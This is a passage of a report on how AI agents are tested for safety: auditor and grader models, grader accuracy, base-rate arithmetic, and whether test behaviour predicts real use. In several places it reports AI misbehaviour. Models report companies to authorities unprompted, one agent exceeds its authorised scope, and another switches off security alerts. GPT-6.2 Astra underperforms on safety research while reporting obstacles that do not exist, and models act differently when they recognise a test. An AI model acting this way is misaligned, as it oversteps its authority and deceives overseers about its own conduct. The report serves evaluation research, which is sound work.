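Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced free software in which one model tests another. A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. For the refund agent, the situation might be that the customer with the broken kettle now makes the false claim about the manager in a second email. A model called the auditor turns the description into a full scenario. It invents the customer, writes the shop's standing instructions, defines tools for finding orders and making payments, and sends the first email to the model under test.

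When the model under test asks to look up the kettle, the auditor makes up an order record and returns it as the tool's result, because there is no real order database. The auditor continues to play both the customer and the shop's computer systems, adapting to what the model does. If the model refuses to pay £400, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try a different story. An audit lasts up to 30 turns by default, according to *Inspect Petri*, the manual from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the software.

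Another model then grades the transcript. It picks out the relevant passages, uses them to write a summary, and scores the agent from 1 to 10 on each behaviour in a list, such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself. Anthropic found that graders invented fewer details when they had to quote the evidence first. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores, then revise their seed instructions.

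Anthropic tested 14 models this way, using 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and grader, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 gradings for each model under test. In one set of scenarios, the models did routine office work at invented companies whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company without asking anyone, sometimes even when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean and the files described this as safe.

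Petri's main advantage is speed. One of Anthropic's experiments had taken more than an afternoon to build from scratch, and rebuilding it in Petri took about 15 minutes. But Petri's average scores are a poor measure of how common a behaviour is, because many of the scenarios are not designed to provoke it.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that measures one behaviour at a time. The evaluator describes a behaviour rather than a scenario. For the refund agent, it might be paying more than the rules allow because a customer claims that someone senior has approved it. Bloom then works in four stages:

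1. A model writes a fuller account of the behaviour and the ways it could appear.
2. A model drafts scenarios that might provoke it, each with a simulated user and a set of instructions.
3. A model plays out the scenarios, again acting as both the user and the tools.
4. A grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of runs that score at least 7. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer version, creates one to five simulated tools for each agent scenario. It can also produce variations, for example by changing a name or making the request more urgent. A hundred scenarios plus two variations of each would give 300 tests, which is the reference programme's allowance for one agent.

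Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. By May 2026, when IT Brief New Zealand covered the next version, Anthropic had connected Petri to Bloom and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that no AI company would control it.

In a standard Petri audit, the auditor writes the instructions and chooses the tools, so the audit tests a model in an invented job rather than the agent an operator uses. The third version also fixes this problem, with an add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* that runs the model inside its real scaffold, with the real instructions and tool definitions. The add-on comes ready for the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but to use it on the refund agent, someone would first have to connect that agent's scaffold. The auditor still makes up the results of most tool calls.

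### Faults in machine-written tests

An auditor can cause the behaviour it is testing for. In Anthropic's scenarios about wrongdoing, early auditors sometimes asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" A model that then contacted the authorities was following a hint rather than acting on its own. Other auditors gave up after one refusal. Anthropic reduced both problems by rewriting the auditor's instructions, but did not eliminate them.

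Some auditors also made basic errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model under test about 10 per cent of the time and made at least one tool call in the wrong format in about 30 per cent of transcripts. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. A large programme would still need to discard faulty audits automatically, since a 1 per cent fault rate would spoil 90,000 runs a year.

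The choice of auditor can change the result. Gupta and colleagues had four auditor models run the same scenarios on a model with hidden instructions to become more and more cheerful. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the instructed model scored only about one point higher than an ordinary one. With the other auditors, the difference was about six points. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor was bad at provoking the behaviour. If the evaluator changes the auditor mid-year, scores from before and after the change will not be comparable.

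Models are better at varying a scenario than at inventing a good one. Anthropic recommends that people supply the main ideas and check the variations. Relying on variations limits how much evidence the extra tests provide. One of Bloom's settings produces 50 tests by writing ten scenarios and four variations of each. If the agent always treats a scenario and its variations alike, the variations add no more information than repeated runs would. The upper limit on its failure rate after 50 clean tests is then 26 per cent instead of 5.8 per cent.

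Another problem is that the auditor invents the tool results, and according to Anthropic it may struggle to imitate complicated software or large calculations. In a long test of the refund agent, the auditor could forget an earlier refund and report a balance £38 too high. The agent might then pay twice because of the auditor's mistake. An evaluator could instead use ordinary software for common tools such as order databases and payment systems, and have a model write only the customer's emails. The agent may also recognise simulated scenarios as tests.

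An operator's own instructions are another source of tests. Agent-Pex, a tool from Microsoft, extracts rules from an agent's instructions, checks transcripts against them and can write tests designed to make the agent break them. Microsoft used it on more than 5,000 transcripts of simulated customer service. The tool would suit a programme in which every agent has different instructions, because nobody would have to read 30,000 sets of them. However, Microsoft does not report how often Agent-Pex agrees with human readers. Such a tool can also miss dangers the operator never mentioned. For example, if a shop forgot to forbid refunds to a different bank account, the tool would have no rule to test.

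### Searching transcripts and checking the environment

Evaluators can search transcripts for a particular behaviour instead of asking a model to score everything. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* offers two kinds of search. The simpler one looks for text patterns. An example from UK AISI finds every message in which an agent writes "password", "secret" or "token". This takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. However, it would flag an agent that tells a customer how to reset a password, and miss one that reveals a password without using any of those words.

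The other kind, like Docent, has a model answer a question about each transcript, such as whether the agent misled the customer about the manager's consent. These searches can recognise the same behaviour in different words, but they tend to find blatant cases better than subtle ones. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how CAISI staff used such tools to find and fix cases of cheating in their own tests.

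UK AISI recommends reading at least a few transcripts by hand before automating the search. The evaluator can then build a validation set, a list of transcripts with the correct answer for each. Meridian Labs suggests a separate set for each search. A programme that looked for six behaviours and wanted 300 marked transcripts for each would need 450 hours of reading, at 15 minutes per transcript.

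A program can often grade a run without using a model, either by comparing the environment before and after the run or by examining the tool calls that the scaffold carried out. Uchibeke used such a program to identify payments to forbidden recipients.

A test that checks only the final state can miss dangerous steps taken to reach it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that managed a company's cloud computers. The agents completed their tasks but departed from the expected policies, and the existing checks did not detect this. A refund agent could also pay the correct £38 without looking up the order. The ledger would be correct, but the agent would have paid a dishonest customer too. A program can catch this if it also checks the sequence of tool calls.

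The best method depends on the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Checking by program | Reading by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Paying too much or paying the wrong person | Settles it, if the environment records every payment | Adds little and may miss cases |
| Skipping a required check | Settles it, if the rule names the steps | Helps when several routes are acceptable |
| Continuing after an order to stop | Counts the actions that followed | Can judge whether the agent was only finishing safely |
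| Exceeding the assigned scope | Works if the evaluator can list what is allowed | Needed when the scope depends on what the user meant |
| Misreporting | Catches wrong amounts and dates | Needed for omissions and misleading wording |
| Trying to do harm and failing | Finds requests that the tools rejected | Needed for plans that never reached a tool |

Neither method can establish why an agent acted as it did. An agent that paid £400 may have believed the customer, misread the limit or ignored it. The model's written reasoning is evidence, but it may not reflect what caused the action.

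Program checks depend on a working environment. In a Petri audit, the auditor makes up the payment system, so a program has no ledger to inspect. It could still check whether the agent requested a payment above £100, but not how a real payment system would have responded. Building working test copies of the tools costs more at first but makes much of the grading cheap and exact.

### How accurate graders are

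In Uchibeke's study, two models also read the transcripts that the program had checked, so their results can be compared directly with the program's. Grok 4.6 recognised 99.1 per cent of the transfers that the program had confirmed, with only three false alarms. Mistral Medium 3.5 recognised 64.4 per cent and missed 3,356. The transfers it reported were almost always real, so an evaluator who checked only those would have thought it an excellent grader.

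Uchibeke also measured how often the two graders agreed, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement, because two graders who hardly ever flag anything will agree on most transcripts whatever they contain. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 transcripts and each flags six, but only one transcript is flagged by both. They agree on that one and on the 989 that neither flagged, or 99 per cent. Two graders who each flagged six transcripts at random would agree on about 98.81 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.9900 − 0.9881) ÷ (1 − 0.9881), or about 0.16. If each grader had flagged half the transcripts and they had still agreed on 99 per cent,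 kappa would be 0.98.

Across all 222,400 runs that both models graded, kappa was 0.772. It varied greatly between the five sets of payment rules and was only 0.167 at Level 3, where the agent could pay one recipient up to $500. Without the payment check, agents at that level requested a payment in 13 of 15,969 runs. With so few events, a handful of disagreements can make kappa very low even when the graders agree on most transcripts. The graders agreed poorly, however, on the rare cases that mattered, and a programme looking for rare dangerous acts would have the same problem.

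At Level 5, where agents had no permission to pay anyone, about a quarter of runs without the check contained a successful payment, so rarity can't explain the kappa of 0.521 at that level. Kappa measures how well the two models agree with each other, not with people. Uchibeke planned to have people mark about 300 runs but did not finish this before publication.

In the international joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues found that the larger of two grader models disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The smaller model's developer claimed support only for English.

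The machine graders were usually more lenient than the human reviewers. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed them for starting, but some graders passed them because they had not finished. One grader recorded that the agent had begun the task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. Graders also misjudged the tasks, and one classified moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both graders were stricter than the human reviewers.

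Human marks are imperfect too. Reviewers in the exercise disagreed about some cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The figures are also imprecise because there were so few tasks in each language, but they suggest that an evaluator should define what counts as a failure for each task before anyone grades it.

Gupta and colleagues got better results after adjusting their grader's instructions. They marked 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Most disagreements were over transcripts in the middle of the scale, which matter less if the evaluator only wants to find clear cases. The researchers had developed the instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so the comparison probably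 favours them.

Forty transcripts are too few for a large programme to rely on, because the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92. A correlation also does not give the false-alarm rate, which largely determines how much work people will have. Even if a grader wrongly flagged none of 40 harmless transcripts, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

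A model can give the same transcript different scores when it grades it more than once. When Anthropic had the same model grade Petri transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models almost never changed their scores when regrading a transcript, whereas GPT-5's scores varied much more. Consistent grading makes results easier to reproduce, but a consistent grader can still repeat the same mistake.

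### What small error rates do to a large programme

If one flagged run were enough to fail an agent, even a grader that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless runs would fail nearly every harmless agent. A harmless agent has 300 runs, and the chance that at least one of them is flagged is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95 per cent.

People would therefore have to check the flags. If all 9 million runs were harmless, the grader would flag 90,000 of them. Reviewing these at 15 minutes each would take 22,500 hours a year, the work of 13 to 14 full-time staff, and would cost $2.25 million at $100 an hour. That is about 1 per cent of the work of reading every transcript. A programme could afford this, but staff who spent their days reading harmless transcripts might start to dismiss flags too quickly, just as tired users approve an agent's requests without reading them.

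The evaluator could instead ignore agents with only a few flags. A harmless agent would have three false flags on average, and only about 3 per cent of harmless agents would have seven or more. But if an agent misbehaved in 1 per cent of its runs and the grader caught every case, it would have about six flags on average. A threshold of seven would miss about 60 per cent of such agents. Counting flags works for common faults but not for rare ones, because a single transcript may be the only evidence of a rare fault.

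Similar arithmetic applies to whole agents. Suppose 1 per cent of the 30,000 agents are dangerous. A screening test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous agents (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones (its specificity):

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Harmless agents | 1,485 | 28,215 | 29,700 |
| All agents | 1,755 | 28,245 | 30,000 |

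Only 270 of the 1,755 flagged agents, about 15 per cent, are dangerous. Harmless agents are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If 10 per cent of all agents were dangerous, about 67 per cent of those flagged by the same test would be dangerous. A flag should therefore lead to closer examination, not an automatic ban. Operators would have good reason to object if a regulator published the list of flagged agents.

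Reaching 95 per cent specificity would be difficult. If any flagged run counts against an agent, the grader must wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless run in 5,850. To confirm a rate that low, an evaluator would have to run the grader on about 17,500 harmless transcripts and get no false flags. People would need nearly 4,400 hours to establish that those transcripts were harmless. The evaluator could use the same set for every agent, but would have to retest the grader whenever its model or instructions changed.

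### Blind spots that models share

An additional grader helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the 1,755 flagged agents take a second test that is as accurate as the first. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag 243 of the 270 dangerous agents and about 74 of the 1,485 harmless ones, so 77 per cent of the agents that fail both tests will be dangerous. If it still flags 243 dangerous agents but repeats half of the first test's false alarms, about 740 harmless agents will also fail both tests, and only 25 per cent of those that fail both will be dangerous.

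Models from the same family may well share mistakes because they have similar training. If that training taught them to treat a small unapproved payment as good service, an agent may make the payment and a grader from the same family may not flag it. The evidence for this is limited. In Anthropic's comparison of five graders, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other graders did. Its scores for other models were closer to those of the other graders. Anthropic calls this slight evidence of bias. The two Claude graders agreed with each other more than any other pair did, which could mean that both were right or that they shared an error.

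An evaluator can reduce the problem by using graders from different companies, so that at least one comes from outside the agent's own model family. How to combine their answers depends on which mistakes are worse. If either grader can flag a run, the pair will miss fewer dangerous acts but raise more false alarms. If both must agree, the pair can catch no more than the weaker grader does. In Uchibeke's study, that rule would have caught at most 64.4 per cent of the confirmed transfers, although one grader had found nearly all of them. Extra graders also use more tokens. The two in that study used 47.4 per cent of the total, almost as many as the agents.

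An evaluator needs cases with known answers to find mistakes that all the graders make, because adding more graders will not reveal them. Gupta and colleagues gave ten models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering the user, and compared them with ordinary versions of the same models. Bloom's scores clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the model had been instructed to promote itself. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary version promoted itself about as often, so the failure to separate that pair was not a grading error.

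A testing programme could check its grader by planting transcripts with known errors among the ones it normally grades. Staff might take a transcript of a correct refund, change the payment from £38 to £138 and leave the closing message unchanged. If the grader caught 90 of 100 such cases, its estimated sensitivity to that kind of error would be 90 per cent, give or take six percentage points. However, planted errors are likely to be easier to spot than real ones, because the person who makes them already knows what the problem looks like. A programme should therefore add real failures to the test set as it finds them.

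People also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that no grader flagged, because reviewing only flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed failures. Reading 300 unflagged transcripts would take 75 hours. Even if staff found nothing wrong, up to 1 per cent of the rest could still contain a missed failure, which would be as many as 90,000 runs in the reference programme. Random reading can therefore show that a grader is missing a common kind of failure, but it is unlikely to find rare ones. Staff could improve their chances by reading more transcripts from agents that control large sums.

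The readers should give their own marks before they see the grader's. In the joint exercise, the organisers kept the models' assessments off the main marking sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers, as participants in the previous round had suggested. Having two people mark some of the same transcripts would also show how often people disagree. If two careful readers disagree on 10 per cent of cases, the evaluator should clarify the rules before blaming the grader for disagreeing with readers at a similar rate.

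## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

Even a perfect grader can only establish how an agent behaved during the test. A test's predictive validity is how well its results forecast the agent's behaviour in use. If the refund agent overpays in 1 per cent of test runs and later overpays in about 1 per cent of real refunds, the test has predicted well. A test that gets the rate wrong may still rank agents correctly. A shop could then use it to choose between two suppliers' agents, but not to estimate how much money it would lose.

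Behaviour under test can fail to predict behaviour in use for four reasons. The test may differ from real use, for example because the invented customers write tidy emails while real ones send half a sentence and a blurred photograph. The model may recognise the test and act differently. The developer may have tuned the agent to the test, perhaps by adding an instruction about customers who claim a manager's consent. The agent or its surroundings may also change after the test, for example when the shop starts selling gift cards.

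*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from a test: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in use, and a pass must reflect safety in general rather than a learned ability to pass. More runs would help only with the first condition. Measured safety can also depend on the form of the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that it can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

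### Tests compared with later use

OpenAI has checked some of its forecasts of how models will behave against how they behaved after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

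When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, this replay method usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, replay predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those prompts. It was less successful at predicting the rate itself. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although it did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially.

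The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system, and had little to do with changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even with perfectly representative tasks, an evaluator could therefore get a poor forecast if the test harness differs slightly from the real product.

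Rates of misbehaviour also changed after release. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Under the configuration rule, an agent counts as a different agent after each such change.

These were mostly chat conversations, and the grader judged one reply at a time. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents on long tasks. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's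 *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). An evaluator relying on the tests would have overestimated how dangerous these agents were.

Test cases were only roughly matched to real ones, and six models are a small sample. Both studies come from OpenAI, which tested its own models on records that outsiders cannot see. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review in which Transluce's staff would work inside OpenAI and assess how well its internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

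### How evaluators measure recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this might be a test". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The study reported that evaluation awareness, measured this way, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. The run aimed only to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so a developer can increase evaluation awareness without intending to.

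Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead showed 12 models a mixture of 746 transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked questions such as whether someone had a genuine need for the answer. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript received a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each company's family, the newest model did best.

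Asking models to spot tests tends to give an upper limit on how often they notice tests while working, since a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. The results also depend on which model wrote the real transcripts. In one experiment, every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most lifelike, so an evaluator could change the ranking of models by changing the mix of transcripts.

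Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look there for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied. Most operators and most outside evaluators don't have this access.

Developers report high or rising awareness of being tested in their newest models. Anthropic's investigators examined internal signals in transcripts of automated audits and scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected one of its choices. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator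 thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is also much more aware than its predecessors, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The companies use different measures, so their results cannot be used to determine whose model is the most aware.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave as it would have otherwise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models remark that they are being tested, the remark has little effect on what they do.

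Experiments that change only what the model believes about the test give the clearest evidence. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents that they were being tested, the agents' performance did not change significantly. Telling them what the test measured shifted performance substantially, and a correct description shifted it in the opposite direction from a wrong one. Infobae reports that agents that correctly guessed on their own that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time. The second group presumably mistook a genuine warning for an attack and ignored it.

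Some newer models may react to the mere mention of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Because the line mentions behaviour as well as a test, it may also have revealed what was being tested. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

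Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of awareness that it was being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, with little effect on other tests, according to the company's account quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that the model spots misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, and that it would do the same with real users.

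Weaker evidence comes from comparing runs in which a model happened to suspect a test with runs in which it didn't. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a crudely designed hazard could be easier both to recognise as a test and to refuse. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse to pour a liquid. It then decided that the test probably required pouring it, and did so.

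Agents can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which recreated the July attack on Hugging Face, describes a model that concluded it was in a test of its abilities, so it tried creative methods outside its permitted scope. OpenAI's agents had also recognised a test environment during the real attack. An agent that mistakes real systems for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid.

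An evaluator cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed margin to every score, because the error may go in either direction and differs between models. cheema criticises Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving the share of transcripts in which awareness affected a choice, but little indication of whether the choices became safer or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

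### Agents tuned to the test

A developer can tune an agent to a test without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose the refund agent fails the task in which a customer claims the manager has approved a £400 refund. The shop adds an instruction to ignore claims about the manager. The agent then passes the retest, but it may still pay a customer who says head office has approved a £90 refund.

Good results after a known failure are hard to interpret. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which an agent is given a very difficult or impossible task that could lead it to go beyond its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but a developer that knows about one kind of failure can train against it specifically. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that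 the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

An evaluator can check whether an agent has been tuned to its tests by comparing its results on old and new tasks. If the refund agent passes 147 of 150 tasks that operators have seen and 135 of 150 that no operator has seen, its pass rate drops from 98 to 90 per cent. The eight-point difference has a margin of error of about five points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator should write all 300 tasks together and hold back half at random, because otherwise the new ones might be harder. This comparison works only for common failures. If the agent failed no tasks in either half, the evaluator would learn nothing about tuning to rare dangers.

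Training against known failures can also make an agent safer in use. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks inside the company, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into tests. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour when internal use resumed. It probably helped that the tests were based on real incidents rather than ones evaluators had imagined.

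### How volume makes prediction harder

A programme testing 30,000 agents would save money by reusing scenarios, but each use gives another operator or supplier a chance to see them. Operators will want transcripts of failed runs so they can repair their agents. Suppose each agent needs 60 scenarios, each scenario takes an hour to write at $100 an hour, and 1 operator in 1,000 passes on what it sees. The table shows the effect of retiring a scenario after it has been used to test a given number of agents.

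| Agents tested with each scenario | Scenarios needed in a year | Cost of writing them | Chance that a scenario leaks before it is retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36,000 | $3.6 million | 5% |
| 200 | 9,000 | $900,000 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | $180,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 360 | $36,000 | 99% |

Retiring each scenario after using it to test 50 agents would add about a fifth to the $16.6 million cost of the runs, which seems affordable. But a handful of model suppliers would still see nearly all the scenarios, however quickly the programme replaced them, because their computers receive the text of every test. The programme would also need contracts that forbid suppliers to train on the tests, and some way to check that they comply.

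Even a scenario that never leaks can look like a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". If one model writes thousands of customers for a testing programme, they may share habits that reveal that they are simulated. An auditor model that simulates tools by inventing order records may also reveal the test by contradicting itself.

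According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The programme would therefore have to keep paying to improve its environments even if the agents' jobs stayed the same.

### Copying real use

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to build it from real work. An operator could give the evaluator a copy of last month's mailbox and order database, with names and card details removed. The agent would then encounter the misspelt surnames, duplicate orders and contradictory notes that someone writing test tasks would probably leave out. If preparing and checking each agent's copy took two days of staff time, 30,000 copies a year would need about 290 full-time staff and cost $48 million, nearly three times as much as the test runs.

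Replaying recorded tasks avoids some of this work, and a replayed conversation looks much less like a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, three measures of test awareness in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Ordinary alignment tests produced remarks about being tested at least 67 times as often as real conversations did.

Replay becomes difficult once an agent uses tools. If the old refund agent searched by order number and the new one searches by surname, the record contains no result for the new search, and the evaluator cannot run an untested agent on the real database to get one. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools for about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. They gave this model the original tool results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past results from other tasks, and read-only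 access to network services.

Another model then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation had no such help, and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of that help. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the judging model could not tell them apart. But this involved OpenAI's own code and its employees' work. An outside programme would need similar access from thousands of operators, many of which may not keep such complete records.

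An operator with a new agent has no records of its use to replay. The operator can use public records instead, but the forecasts are less accurate. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75 with recent private records. WildChat contains chats rather than agents' work, so it would help little with the refund agent.

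A replay of 300 tasks, like any other sample of that size, will usually miss rare failures, and old records contain no examples of dangers that arise from a new tool.

### Watching agents in use instead

Given these difficulties, a regulator might spend its money on monitoring agents at work rather than testing them beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports part of the case for doing so, though it does not recommend replacing testing with monitoring. It concludes that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure, and that understanding a system's risk in practice requires examining real deployments.

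Monitoring agents in use avoids most of the problems with tests. The customers and tools are real, the developer gains nothing by tuning the agent to a fixed set of tasks, and changes to the agent appear in the records as they happen. Records from thousands of copies soon provide far more evidence than 300 test runs.

Real use also produces failures that evaluators would have been unlikely to think of testing for. Infobae describes an agent at OpenAI whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. An evaluator could easily write a test for that mistake now that it is known.

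Monitoring requires a log of every task's transcript and the agent's configuration at the time. At 1,000 tasks a day each, 30,000 agents would produce 30 million transcripts a day, more than three times as many as the reference programme produces in a year. Simple programs could check every payment, but models could read only a sample of the transcripts. Operators would also have to store a lot of personal information and decide who may see it.

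Each agent needs an identifier that links its actions to its configuration. Otherwise, investigators could not tell whether failures at 20 shops came from the same agent. Someone also has to collect incident reports. Operators have reason to hide embarrassing failures, so a regulator might require reports or protect those who make them. Operators would also have to report how much work their agents did, because incident reports alone do not give a failure rate, and ten wrong payments in 1,000 refunds is a much higher rate than ten in 10 million.

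Even with good records, monitors can miss misalignment. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles during safety research, which the company's automated monitors had not flagged as misalignment. The researchers confirmed the pattern only by building a test that compared safety research with otherwise similar tasks.

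The main objection to relying on monitoring is that some failures cannot be undone, even if they happen only once. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent overpay by £60 once in 1,000 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, the shop loses £600 a day, or £1,800 if staff take three days to notice. Monitoring is a reasonable way to find such a fault. But if the agent sends the shop's customer list to a stranger, the shop cannot undo the leak, even if staff notice within a minute. Nor can it recover deleted records that had no backup, or money that has left the country.

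Releasing an agent gradually helps with the first kind of loss more than the second. If the shop sends the agent only 1 per cent of its refunds for a month, a frequent fault will do a hundredth of the damage before someone finds it. A single leak of the whole customer list would be as bad as under a full release, though less likely to happen that month.

This objection justifies testing before release only if the tests can find the failure. A test of 300 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss an agent that leaks the list once in 100,000 tasks, and a targeted test that found nothing would still be weak evidence that the agent is safe. To prevent harm that cannot be undone, the shop would gain more from removing the agent's access to the full list, which works whether or not the model detects a test. Tests could then focus on dangerous actions the agent must be able to take to do its job,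 while monitoring covers frequent, repairable mistakes.

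## Annual certificates: existing schemes and lessons from other products

A shop choosing between AI agents to handle refunds can't run thousands of tests on each supplier's product, but it can ask for a certificate. The best-known certificate for agents is AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. A certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months.

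### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

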